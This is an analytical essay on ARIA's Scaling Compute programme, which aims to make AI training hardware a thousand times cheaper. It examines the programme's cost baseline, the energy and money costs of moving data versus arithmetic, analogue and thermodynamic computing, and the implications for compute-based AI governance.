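# ARIA's Scaling Compute thesis: training AI at a thousandth of the cost

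## What did ARIA propose, and what does "a thousandth of the cost" measure?

Scaling Compute is a British research programme that aims to cut the cost of the hardware behind large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000. It was launched in March 2024 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that Parliament created to fund early and risky research. The government's science department sponsors ARIA, and The Next Web (2024) put the agency's total funding at £800 million. Its closest model is DARPA, the American defence research agency. ARIA gives each programme director wide freedom to choose a problem, publish a case for tackling it and select the teams.

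The director of Scaling Compute is Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer. According to an earlier version of ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page, he worked at Intel on chips that carry data as light, then at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and later co-founded Sync Computing, a cloud-computing start-up. He made the case for the programme in stages. *Nature Computes Better* (2023) defined a broad field of research, which ARIA calls an opportunity space. The programme thesis, *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (2023), came out that November, and Bramhavar revised it after the programme launched. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024), set numerical targets based on the thesis and invited teams to apply.

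These models are neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, a computer makes a prediction from some data, measures the error, adjusts every number slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Using the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips that specialise in AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor (GPU). Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators working together.

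### The argument

Bramhavar's case runs in five steps.

1. Demand for computing power is outgrowing supply. In 2024 ARIA put the cost of training a leading model at upwards of £100 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the purchase cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubles every 13 months, as does their need for power.
2. Shrinking transistors no longer pays. For some sixty years each generation of chips gave more computing for less money. Bramhavar holds that this has ended and that better performance now costs more.
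3. AI rests on a few basic operations. Training relies on a narrow set of algorithms, and these call the same computational primitives over and over. The thesis names three: matrix multiplication, matrix inversion, and Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an answer from random draws. A much cheaper way to do one of them could therefore matter across the whole industry.
4. Nature shows that efficient processing is possible. Natural systems typically keep no separate memory, put up with noise, and do not work in the fixed time steps of a digital clock.
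5. Hardware that borrows these traits could cut costs radically. Bramhavar cites proposals for analogue and optical devices with projected efficiency gains of more than a thousandfold, at the price of limited precision, which AI seems able to tolerate.

He words the second step too strongly, because conventional hardware is still getting cheaper for the work it does. Epoch AI also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, faster than their cost rises, which works out at roughly a third more computing per pound each year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take about 24 years, so there is still a case for looking beyond conventional hardware.

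I would expect most of the disagreement to fall on the move from the fourth step to the fifth.

The brain proves that processing can take very little power, but ARIA's target concerns money. A factory might not be able to make such a machine cheaply, and the machine might not be able to train the networks now in use. Bramhavar acknowledged in 2023 that physical devices for matrix inversion still lacked hardware demonstrations, and that the alternative training algorithms had not yet been shown to work at scale.

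Bramhavar attributes the energy and time that AI takes to both mathematical operations and the movement of data to memory and between processors. A candidate technology has to address both, or work at a scale large enough to spread the energy and time used to move data over more computation.

### Two claims and four budgets

ARIA designed the programme to demonstrate that the hardware cost of training large AI models can fall by a factor of more than 1,000, and that this can happen "without primarily relying on leading-edge fabrication facilities", the few factories able to make the most advanced chips. The word "primarily" allows some use of these factories.

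The consultation on the thesis led ARIA to target training rather than inference. Bramhavar found that the vast majority of research on AI hardware already served inference, for technical and commercial reasons, while the abilities of AI depend on training. In 2024 he also told Dina Genkina of IEEE Spectrum that a world-class AI researcher must either join a very large technology company or raise £100 million, and that this determines who does the research and which problems they work on. ARIA has since shifted much of its attention to inference, but when Bramhavar asked the funded teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, they overwhelmingly preferred to keep it, as he reported in *Moving Targets in AI* (2025).

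The call divided the money as follows.

| Area | What teams had to deliver | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Bold Solutions | Working hardware for matrix inversion, matrix multiplication or connections between chips, suited to existing CMOS (standard silicon) factories | up to £26m |
| Bold Ideas | Laboratory prototypes of more radical concepts, with no restriction to CMOS | up to £8m |
| System-level simulation | Open-source software to predict how well a full-scale system would work and what it would cost | up to £5m |
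| Test and evaluation | Independent checks on the targets and on the teams' cost estimates | about £3m |

These sums add up to the £42 million that Data Center Dynamics reported at the launch. The programme has since grown to nearly £100 million, according to ARIA's current *Scaling Compute* page, with half of that for a laboratory that tests inference hardware.

ARIA sets very specific targets for some individual components. A device for matrix inversion must come within 1% of the right answer on random positive semi-definite matrices, in a tenth of the time and with a thousandth of the energy of the best known alternative. For matrix multiplication, ARIA asks for efficiency across the whole system and lets teams choose the precision, provided that a model can still be trained to the required quality.

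### How MLPerf measures training

That quality requirement comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. Entrants train a specified model on a specified data set, and their score is the elapsed time until the model reaches a set quality. ARIA plotted time against cost for three MLPerf tests and set its target as a frontier on that chart, meaning the line of systems that no other system beats on both time and cost.

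Measuring how long a training run takes to reach a set quality exposes changes that raise the number of operations per second but leave a worse model, as Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*. The harm from low-precision arithmetic may appear only late in training, and models trained in some number formats never match the quality of full precision. Processing more examples at a time can also increase the computation needed to reach the same accuracy, by about 30% in one image-recognition test when the number rose from 4,000 to 16,000. A test of speed alone would be nearly useless for analogue hardware, because such hardware is inherently imprecise.

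MLPerf times are not prices, however, and ARIA had to supply the cost side itself.

### The £4.4 million example

The call's one worked example is a system of 512 H100s that completed the MLPerf test based on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, in 58.3 minutes. ARIA put the total of capital and operational costs at £4.4 million. The time fits other results. NVIDIA had needed 64.3 minutes with the same number of H100s one round earlier, and it attributed an improvement of about 10% in the later round to software.

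The total makes little sense as the price of an hour's computing. Simple division shows why:

- £4.4 million ÷ 512 GPUs ≈ £8,600 per GPU
- 512 GPUs × 58.3 minutes ≈ 500 GPU-hours
- £4.4 million ÷ 500 GPU-hours ≈ £8,800 per GPU-hour

The £4.4 million appears to be the cost of having the machine, and the 58.3 minutes describe how fast it is. If the £4.4 million were the price of using the machine for that long, it would come to £8,800 per GPU per hour, which nobody pays. As a price for the hardware, £8,600 per GPU is more plausible, though low, since H100s sold for tens of thousands of dollars at the time. ARIA may have counted manufacturing cost, or only part of the machine's working life. If the same machine ran without a break for four years, this run's share of the cost would be about £120.

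A thousandfold cut then means something like a £4,400 machine that does the work of all 512 H100s in the same time. That price is about half of what the calculation allows for a single H100. It does not mean that a training run now billed at £4.4 million would cost £4,400.

The test also doesn't produce a finished model. It covers about one billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Salvator's NVIDIA article *Acing the Test*. NVIDIA gives 3.7 trillion tokens as the best amount for a model of this size, and projects that a system that passes the test in 3.92 minutes would need eight days for the full training. By the same ratio, ARIA's 512 GPUs would need about four months.

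ARIA says the £4.4 million is too low because it leaves out many capital costs, including cooling and the switch chips and optical cables that connect the GPUs. The programme also funds better connections between chips, so the baseline omits some of the spending that those projects are meant to reduce. The omissions could also make the overall saving much smaller than a thousandfold. For illustration, if the missing items came to a tenth of the counted cost, or £440,000, and new hardware cut only the counted part a thousandfold, the whole bill would fall from £4.84 million to about £444,000, making it about eleven times smaller.

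ARIA set out to fix the estimate. In June 2024, it requested a test-and-evaluation team and offered up to £1 million for cost models that would include connections, cooling and energy as well as processors. In February 2025, it issued a second request, offering up to £2 million for regular benchmarking until September 2027, and acknowledged that both the chosen models and the baseline costs were changing.

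MLPerf's training tests and results have changed a lot since the 2024 baseline. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page lists the GPT-3 test for the last time in version 4.1, and Llama 3.1 405B, a larger language model, in the next version. By June 2026 the suite included DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion adjustable numbers. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports training DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. In the same document, Hewlett Packard Enterprise says it cut the Llama 3.1 405B test from 475 minutes to 50 on a single rack, in the division with looser rules, by changing only the training settings. Comparing a new chip with the 2024 baseline would attribute such gains to the chip, even though they required no new hardware.

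### What success would look like

ARIA does not expect anyone to build the £4,400 machine within the programme's four years. Teams in the two hardware areas must show working prototypes by the end of the second phase. In the third phase, they must show by analysis how a full-scale system could meet the target. The Bold Solutions teams must also show that their devices suit large-scale manufacture. Bramhavar told Genkina that the aim was a "viable path" to the goal that others would then take up, with large effects over about a decade. Much of the final verdict will therefore rest on simulations and cost estimates.

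### Access and control

Bramhavar observed in 2023 that few firms could still afford to make leading-edge chips, and that access to the technology had become a major geopolitical issue. If older and more common factories could make competitive AI hardware, as the second claim holds, more countries and companies could supply it, and universities and small firms could afford to train models that only the largest companies can train today.

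The same change would weaken one of the main tools for governing AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its chips because large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can refuse customers, computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. Chip registers, reporting rules for large training runs and export controls all depend on some of these facts. The paper lists hardware progress among the limits of this approach.

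If both of ARIA's claims proved true, most of those conditions would erode. A £4,400 machine that replaced 512 GPUs would barely show up in sales records or power bills, and a wider choice of factories would make it harder to deny anyone the chips. Some control might survive, because the richest developers would probably spend their savings on even larger systems, which would remain visible, and a new kind of chip could have only one or two manufacturers. But far more people could obtain a level of capability that now requires a conspicuous cluster.

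ARIA requires applicants to identify major ethical, legal and regulatory risks. In an ARIA interview in October 2023, the interviewer asked Bramhavar whether his plans conflicted with those of Davidad, a fellow programme director. Davidad worried about the risks of more computing power for AI and wanted to certify mathematically that AI systems are safe to deploy in critical uses. Bramhavar replied that the success of both programmes would let society ensure that AI is "both safe and transformative". Certification could help developers who want to prove their systems safe, but it would do little about developers who don't, whom controls on scarce chips can reach.

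## Is the cost of training set by moving data or by arithmetic?

The answer depends on whether cost is measured in time, energy or money. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Within one such multiplication, arithmetic determines how long the work takes, and moving data uses less than a fifth of the energy. But memory accounts for most of the money spent on a chip's components.

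Bramhavar counted both costs and did not claim that either dominates, so what matters is how large each part is.

### The energy of a bit

In *Nature Computes Better*, Bramhavar put the energy needed to flip a bit at about 1,000 times the fundamental limit, and the energy needed to send that bit across a chip at 10,000 times the energy of flipping it. The limit comes from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, this is about 0.003 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule).

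*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects published figures for real chips, some of which are far higher than Bramhavar's.

| Operation on one bit | Implied by Bramhavar's ratios | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flip it | 3 attojoules | 100 to 100,000 attojoules |
| Send it across a chip | 30,000 attojoules | 600,000 attojoules |
| Read it from main memory | not given | about 5,000,000 attojoules |

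The two figures in the first row differ because they measure different things. Bramhavar's document links to a LessWrong post, hippke's *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, which puts a modern transistor at 1,175 times the limit, not counting the wires. Ho and colleagues measure a logic gate, which contains several transistors. They estimate that sending a bit across a chip takes 6 to 6,000 times as much energy as flipping it. Bramhavar was right that sending data over a distance takes a lot of energy, but his factor of 10,000 is too high for working circuits.

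Whole arithmetic operations show a similar gap. The best-known table dates from 2014 and is reproduced in Sze's *Data Movement Dominates Energy Consumption*. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (a picojoule is a million attojoules), while reading one such number from main memory takes 640. Arithmetic now takes less energy. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts a 32-bit operation at 1.31 picojoules on a later generation of chips, with almost no change in the energy needed to read conventional memory.

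AI accelerators narrow the gap with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, use these figures for Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100:

- one operation in a matrix multiplication: 0.70 picojoules
- one byte from the small memory next to the arithmetic units: 12.7 picojoules
- one byte from the larger cache that the whole chip shares: 37.7 picojoules
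- one byte from HBM: 104.9 picojoules
- one byte over a link to another GPU: 64 picojoules

Fetching a two-byte number from HBM therefore takes as much energy as 300 operations. On the A100, main memory takes only about eight times as much energy per byte as memory on the chip, though *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common rule that puts the ratio at about 100. On-chip memory also takes more energy per bit as it grows, because signals have farther to travel. In *LLMET* (2026), enlarging one type from 40 megabytes to a gigabyte raises that energy more than fivefold.

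These ratios do not give the total, because a chip can use a number many times once it has fetched it.

### Time

Engineers measure this reuse in operations per byte. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, since each of the n² results needs n multiplications and about n additions. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes if each number takes two bytes. The ratio is n/3 operations per byte, provided that the chip reads or writes each number only once.

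An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at this precision and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from HBM. Keeping the chip busy therefore takes about 295 operations per byte moved, which the multiplication exceeds once n is above about 890. At n = 8,192 it performs about 2,700 operations per byte, so data arrives faster than the chip can process it and arithmetic limits the speed.

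Multiplying a matrix by a single vector, by contrast, takes about 2n² operations and moves about 2n² bytes, or one operation per byte. An H100 doing this would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed, and faster arithmetic would not help.

Arithmetic tends to limit training because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and reuses the model's weights for all of them. When a model writes an answer for one user, it produces one token at a time, so moving data tends to be the limit. Memory is therefore a harder problem for ARIA's later work on inference than for its original work on training.

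Even in training, faster arithmetic helps only up to a point. Large language models typically have layers about 10,000 numbers wide, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). Multiplying two square matrices of that size takes about 3,300 operations per byte moved, so the H100's arithmetic could become about 11 times faster before memory limited it.

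#### How busy are the chips?

Good software keeps the arithmetic units busy for about 95% of clock cycles during large multiplications, according to Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*. Whole training runs do much worse. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, which compares the useful arithmetic a run completes each second with the chips' theoretical peak. Recent runs give these figures:

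- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026): 21% in steady running on Nvidia B300 GPUs, and 18% after counting the slow periods that follow restarts.
- *EngGPT2* (2026): 21% on average and 31% at best, on up to 512 GPUs.
- *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026): 26% for an image and video model on 256 GPUs, or 33% after a correction for repeated arithmetic.

Waiting for data explains only part of the shortfall. Chips also slow down to stay within their power limits, and restarts waste time. In a later stage of EngGPT2's training, utilisation fell to about 8%, which its developers attribute to how they processed and masked the data. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, still regard arithmetic as the usual bottleneck in commercial training. Leading developers may also achieve higher utilisation than these figures,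 since EngGPT2 used less than a thousandth of the computation of the largest runs of 2024.

Removing every delay and raising utilisation from 21% to 100% would make the run just under five times faster. A thousandfold saving would need another factor of about 210 from elsewhere.

The correction from 26% to 33% also shows that the two costs are hard to separate. During training, a GPU has to keep intermediate results until it calculates how to adjust the model. If they take up too much memory, it discards them and recalculates them later. This adds about a third to the arithmetic, so a shortage of memory looks like a need for more computation.

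#### What happens in larger runs?

Data movement becomes a bigger problem as training spreads over more chips. Developers can give each chip different examples, part of each matrix, some of the layers, or some of the model's "experts", which are sub-networks that each handle only part of the input. All of these methods require chips to exchange data. If chips work on different examples, each must receive about two numbers per batch for every adjustable number in the model, to keep all copies of the model identical.

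Dividing the layers among chips creates idle time, because later chips wait for earlier ones. With P groups of chips and m portions of data, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. For 16 groups and 16 portions, that is 48%. Using 64 portions cuts it to 19%, but each portion is then smaller and allows fewer operations per byte moved. Better schedules can remove the idle time if the chips have enough memory. Larger batches also help, until adding examples barely improves each adjustment to the model.

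Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a theoretical model of a three-month run on H100-class hardware. They found that utilisation starts to fall noticeably above about 10²⁸ operations, some 100 times the largest run at the time. Faster connections could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰. Beyond about 10³¹, delays in passing messages make a three-month run impossible. The model leaves out several practical problems, so real runs may hit these limits at smaller sizes.

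If ARIA's programme succeeds, training runs could reach that threshold sooner. The largest run of 2024 used about 10²⁶ operations, and the same money would buy about 10²⁹ on hardware a thousand times cheaper. Data movement would already slow a run of that size if chips and connections were no faster than in 2024.

### Energy

Liu and colleagues provide a recent breakdown of the energy in a single multiplication. They measured the power use of Nvidia's B200 and fitted a model that assigns energy to each route data can take. For two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 in an 8-bit format, moving data took 17.9% of the energy:

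- 8.0% for reading the shared cache
- 3.8% for reading HBM
- 3.1% for transfers between the two halves of the chip
- 3.0% for delivering data to the processor cores

The other 82.1% includes control circuits and the power the chip draws whatever it is doing, as well as arithmetic. The boundary between moving data and arithmetic is also somewhat arbitrary, because signals travel inside the arithmetic units too. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires used roughly half of a processor's switching power, and they think wires probably use most of it now.

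A memory read uses as much energy as 300 operations, but a large matrix multiplication reuses each value it reads many times, so most of its energy goes to arithmetic. On an A100, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 1.4n³ picojoules for arithmetic and at least 630n² for HBM traffic. The two are equal at n = 450, and at n = 8,192 HBM traffic takes only about 5% as much energy as arithmetic. A matrix-vector multiplication has almost no reuse, so HBM traffic takes more than 99% of the combined energy.

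A run's energy use does not closely track its duration. A chip can fetch data while it calculates, so the transfer adds no delay, but it still uses energy. Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs whose durations were within 10% of each other but whose energy use per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

Wasted energy can also slow a chip down. Large multiplications regularly reach the B200's power limit of about 1,000 watts, and the chip then lowers its clock speed. Liu and colleagues rewrote the multiplication software to move less data. Their version needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best version in Nvidia's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.2% sooner because the clock could run faster.

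Karfakis and colleagues also simulated stacking memory directly on the processor, which makes moving data much more efficient. With the A100's arithmetic units and a 250-watt limit, text generation ran 1.85 times as fast as on a normal 400-watt A100, but training ran only 1.17 times as fast. When they also improved the arithmetic units, training ran 1.47 times as fast.

In another test, doubling a training cluster's memory capacity, memory speed or arithmetic speed saved at most 6% of the energy when the software settings stayed the same. With the settings adjusted to suit the new hardware, doubling the memory capacity saved 28%, because the GPUs no longer had to repeat calculations and could split the matrices less.

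Moving data between chips also uses energy. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) reports that running the same inference work on two GPUs instead of one barely changed the energy used, but using more than two raised it significantly. The test did not cover training, where each exchange of data can serve a much larger batch of work.

### Money

Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the components of their AI chips. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and packaging joins them to the memory. The ranges show how far each share would move if that component cost more or less than the central estimate.

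| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Memory and packaging together make up more than three-quarters of the late-2025 total, whereas data movement made up less than a fifth of the energy breakdown.

Part of the reason is that HBM stores data as well as delivering it, so a developer has to pay for enough capacity to hold the model, however rarely the chip reads it. Scarcity probably matters too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the three HBM manufacturers are effectively sold out and that the shortage is expected to last through 2027. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the roughly $30 billion rise in component spending between 2024 and 2025. If supply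 caught up, memory's share could fall without any change in technology.

These figures complicate ARIA's second aim, to avoid relying primarily on the most advanced factories. Those factories make the logic dies, the smaller part of the component cost. Epoch AI found that the four companies used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but over 90% of its HBM and advanced packaging. A new chip that still needed HBM would depend on the same three suppliers even if an older factory made its logic.

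Epoch AI's shares are based on component cost, which excludes the margin chip designers add to the selling price. If components made up a quarter of the price, for example, getting the memory for free would save the buyer only about 16% unless the margin also fell. Epoch AI also excludes servers, networking, cooling and power equipment, some of which are also missing from ARIA's £4.4 million baseline.

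Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's 2024 study of leading models put it at 2–6% of development cost. By a rough calculation for newer hardware, a B200 running at 1,000 watts for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $3,500 at 10 cents each, while accelerators of this kind sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

However, saving energy reduces more than the electricity bill. When power limits a chip's speed, using less energy per operation lets the chip do more work, which spreads its purchase price over more training. This benefit lasts until something else, such as memory, becomes the limit.

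### The limit on partial savings

If a share f of the cost becomes s times cheaper and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If one part makes up a fraction f of the cost, the gain from improving it cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), even if that part's cost falls to zero.

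| What becomes free | Share of the total | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 14% of component cost | 1.16 times |
| Memory | 63% of component cost | 2.7 times |
| Memory and packaging | 78% of component cost | 4.5 times |
| Data movement | 17.9% of energy in the B200 test | 1.2 times |
| Everything except data movement | 82.1% of energy in the B200 test | 5.6 times |

Training can become a thousand times cheaper only if the parts left unchanged make up less than 0.1% of the original cost. If they made up 0.05%, everything else would have to become about 2,000 times cheaper. Improving a single component would not be enough, because none in Epoch AI's breakdown accounts for close to 99.9% of the cost.

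The formula assumes that the rest of the machine stays the same, but a new design could change it. In-memory computing, which does arithmetic where the numbers are stored, might make some components unnecessary. A much faster chip could also spread the cost of every component over more work, but only if it could be supplied with enough data. A chip with a thousand times the H100's arithmetic speed and the same memory would need to do about 295,000 operations for each byte moved to or from memory to run at full speed. That would take square matrices nearly 900,000 numbers wide, about 90 times the typical width of a layer in a large language model.

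## How could physical processes do the computing more cheaply?

Some circuits do calculations through their natural physical behaviour. For example, currents add where wires meet, and a noisy circuit fluctuates in a pattern from which the inverse of a matrix can be read. Engineers have built small working versions, but the largest savings they report come from projections, simulations and company targets.

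### What the brain proves

Each of the three natural traits that Bramhavar points to suggests a saving:

- A chip that did not separate memory from computing would fetch less data.
- A chip that tolerated noise, and values other than 0 and 1, could use less energy than a digital one, which switches bits at energies far above the random motion of atoms.
- A circuit without a clock can settle straight into an answer.

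Neuromorphic computing imitates features of the brain, mostly the way it unites memory and computing. Bramhavar wants to combine all three traits. On IEEE Spectrum's *Fixing the Future*, he said that neuromorphic systems recognise images well at very low power, but he had not seen one train a large network.

Learning does not inherently require a data centre's worth of power, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over twenty years it uses some 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The 512 H100s in ARIA's example, at 700 watts each, would use that much in about ten hours.

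The comparison does not show which feature of the brain makes it efficient. Brains also learn from different data, start with a structure shaped by evolution, and use a learning method that nobody has identified. A chip could copy all three brain traits that Bramhavar lists and still lack the one that matters most for efficiency. He said in ARIA's *March update* that we know highly efficient intelligence is possible, but "we just don't know how to build it".

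### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

A resistor can multiply two numbers, because the current through it equals its conductance times the voltage across it (Ohm's law). Where wires meet, the currents flowing in add up to the current flowing out (Kirchhoff's current law). A grid of resistors can therefore multiply a matrix by a vector. Each resistor's conductance represents one entry of the matrix, the input voltages represent the vector, and the output currents give the product.

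Take a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and voltages of 1 and 0.5:

- first current: 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2
- second current: 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5

The grid computes all the products at once, and the matrix stays stored in it throughout. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers typically represent a negative number as the difference between the conductances of two resistors.

The thousandfold gains that Bramhavar cites are projections from two proposals. One is a 2019 circuit blueprint by Cosemans and colleagues with a target of 10,000 TOPS/W (trillions of operations per second per watt). The other, *Optical Transformers* (2023) by Anderson and colleagues, proposes using light to do the multiplication.

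The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. At the blueprint's 10,000 TOPS/W, an operation takes 0.1 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), about 7,000 times less than on an H100 running at its peak speed and 700 watts. But Bramhavar also cites a digital accelerator that reached 95.6 TOPS/W with 4-bit numbers, and the blueprint would be only about 100 times as efficient as that.

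#### Precision

A digital circuit can ignore small disturbances because it only has to tell 0 from 1. A current that represents hundreds of values leaves much less room for error. Each extra bit of precision halves the permissible error, and halving random error by averaging takes four times as many measurements. Bramhavar told IEEE Spectrum that designers of analogue hardware spend a lot of resources counteracting noise, which in most cases cancels the benefit.

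He replies that AI may not need the precision. Researchers have kept finding that neural networks work with less precise numbers, and as far as he knows they have not reached the limit.

This is a good argument for analogue inference, which the 4-bit accelerator was designed for. Training is harder because each step changes the weights by small amounts that rounding to low precision can erase. Lower precision makes analogue computing feasible, but it also makes digital chips more efficient, which reduces analogue's advantage.

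#### Conversion

The rest of the computer is digital, so a grid needs converters at its inputs and outputs. An n-by-n grid performs about 2n² operations for 2n conversions, or n operations per conversion, so the conversion overhead per operation falls as the grid gets larger.

To meet the 10,000 TOPS/W target, a grid 1,000 wide could use at most 0.1 picojoules per conversion, even if its resistors used no energy. For another kind of analogue computer, *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) assumes power use that works out at about 0.5 picojoules per reading, five times that limit. A grid 10,000 wide could use that much per conversion and still meet the target, but wire resistance distorts the results more as a grid grows.

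#### Changing the weights

The resistors can stay fixed during inference, but training has to change them at every step. Training also requires three multiplications of roughly equal size for each layer: one to calculate its output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how its weights should change.

The grid already holds the weights needed to compute the output and the error. But computing the changes to the weights means multiplying two new sets of numbers, neither of which is already in the grid. If a digital chip still did that part, the arithmetic could become at most three times cheaper, even if the grid did everything else for free.

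Some designs avoid the separate calculation by adjusting the resistors directly with electrical pulses. Each pulse must change a resistor by a tiny, predictable amount. The energy used for these changes may matter less, because it is spread over all the tokens in a batch, which number in the thousands or more.

ARIA funds work on both analogue hardware and algorithms for training AI on it. Fractile, a chip start-up, is using a £5 million award to develop in-memory analogue multiplication, according to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024). Peter McMahon of Cornell University, who co-wrote *Optical Transformers*, leads a project to design training algorithms that tolerate low-precision analogue hardware, according to ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024).

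### Inverting a matrix with noise

If Ax = b, then x = A⁻¹b, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix A. In *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra* (2023), Aifer, Donatella and colleagues worked out how a physical system could find x. They work at Normal Computing, a start-up that later received ARIA funding.

A single spring illustrates the idea. If a constant force b pulls a spring of stiffness a, its energy is ½ax² − bx, and it comes to rest at x = b/a. Random shaking makes it wobble around that point. The variance of its position is proportional to 1/a, so a stiffer spring wobbles less. Measuring this variance therefore gives the inverse of a without any division.

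A system of connected springs has the energy ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, where x is the system's position, A describes the springs and their connections, and b describes the forces on them. Once the system reaches thermal equilibrium, its average position is A⁻¹b, and its fluctuations are proportional to A⁻¹.

For example, let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with no outside force and noise of strength 1. Each position then has a variance of 2/3. The covariance of the two positions (a measure of how they vary together) is −1/3, so they tend to move in opposite directions. These are the entries of A⁻¹, whose rows are (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3).

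The method needs a positive definite matrix, meaning that any displacement from rest raises the energy. Otherwise the system might never settle.

#### What the hardware has done

Melanson and colleagues, also at Normal, built the system from electrical oscillators before ARIA funded the company. Their circuit board had eight cells and 28 adjustable connections. It inverted 4-by-4 and 8-by-8 matrices, and three copies of the board gave similar results on the 8-by-8 matrices. The error fell as they took more readings but never reached zero, probably because the components differed slightly from their nominal values.

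Melanson and colleagues used a model to estimate that a larger version would become faster than a GPU at about 3,000 dimensions, and would be about ten times faster and more energy-efficient at 10,000. The estimate covers drawing random samples, though they expect similar gains for inversion. It assumes ideal components and a connection between every pair of cells, or about 50 million connections for 10,000 cells.

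ARIA asks for far more: an error within 1%, a tenth of the time and a thousandth of the energy. The accuracy target makes the speed target much harder to meet, because high accuracy takes many readings. If all the springs are about equally stiff, a d-by-d matrix needs roughly (d + 1)/ε² independent readings for a relative error of ε, by standard statistics. The last column assumes one reading per microsecond, which matches the response time in Normal's models.

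| Matrix | Readings for 10% error | Readings for 1% error | Time for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 900 | 90,000 | 0.09 seconds |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 100 seconds |

A GPU inverts a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix in milliseconds. To beat the GPU by a factor of ten, the circuit would have to respond tens of thousands of times faster, or many copies of it would have to work in parallel.

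Computing the inverse from the readings also takes a lot of work. For ten million readings of 1,000 positions, a digital chip would do about ten trillion multiplications, whereas inverting the matrix directly takes about two billion operations. Aifer and colleagues propose using analogue multipliers for these multiplications, one for each entry of the matrix, so a million for a matrix this size.

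Finding A⁻¹b for a single b is easier, because only the average position matters and less noise gives a sharper answer. In simulations by Aifer and colleagues, this method produced rough answers to large problems quickly, while a standard digital method became more accurate if given longer. Preparing the matrix on a digital computer took most of the run time in every case. The simulations left out errors in the analogue components.

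A new Chinese chip, Anatrix's AX100, gives some support to this simpler approach. It represents an equation as a circuit and reads the answer once the circuit settles. The chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). In Anatrix's tests on two AI models, the method cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92% and 56%, or by factors of about 12 and 2. ARIA did not fund this work.

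#### Why cheap inversion could change training

Ordinary training follows the slope of the error downhill. Second-order methods also use the error's curvature, so they can take long steps where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes fast. They need fewer steps, but they must invert a matrix that describes the curvature. ARIA hopes cheap inversion would let researchers revisit such methods.

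For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, the full matrix would have about 3 × 10²² entries. A method called K-FAC replaces it with two much smaller matrices per layer, typically about a thousand numbers wide. In *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization*, Donatella, Duffield and colleagues (2025) ran K-FAC on ordinary chips, measured the time spent inverting these matrices, and estimated how much of that time Normal's thermodynamic hardware would save. ARIA funded the study.

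Inversion took 11% of K-FAC's running time for an image model and 27% for a model that predicts the properties of molecules, so instant inversion would make K-FAC at most 1.12 and 1.37 times faster, respectively. The estimated total gain for the molecule model was about 50% over the benchmark's usual training method, but part of that came from K-FAC itself. Inversion takes a larger share of the time in some language models with large vocabularies, so the gain could be bigger there.

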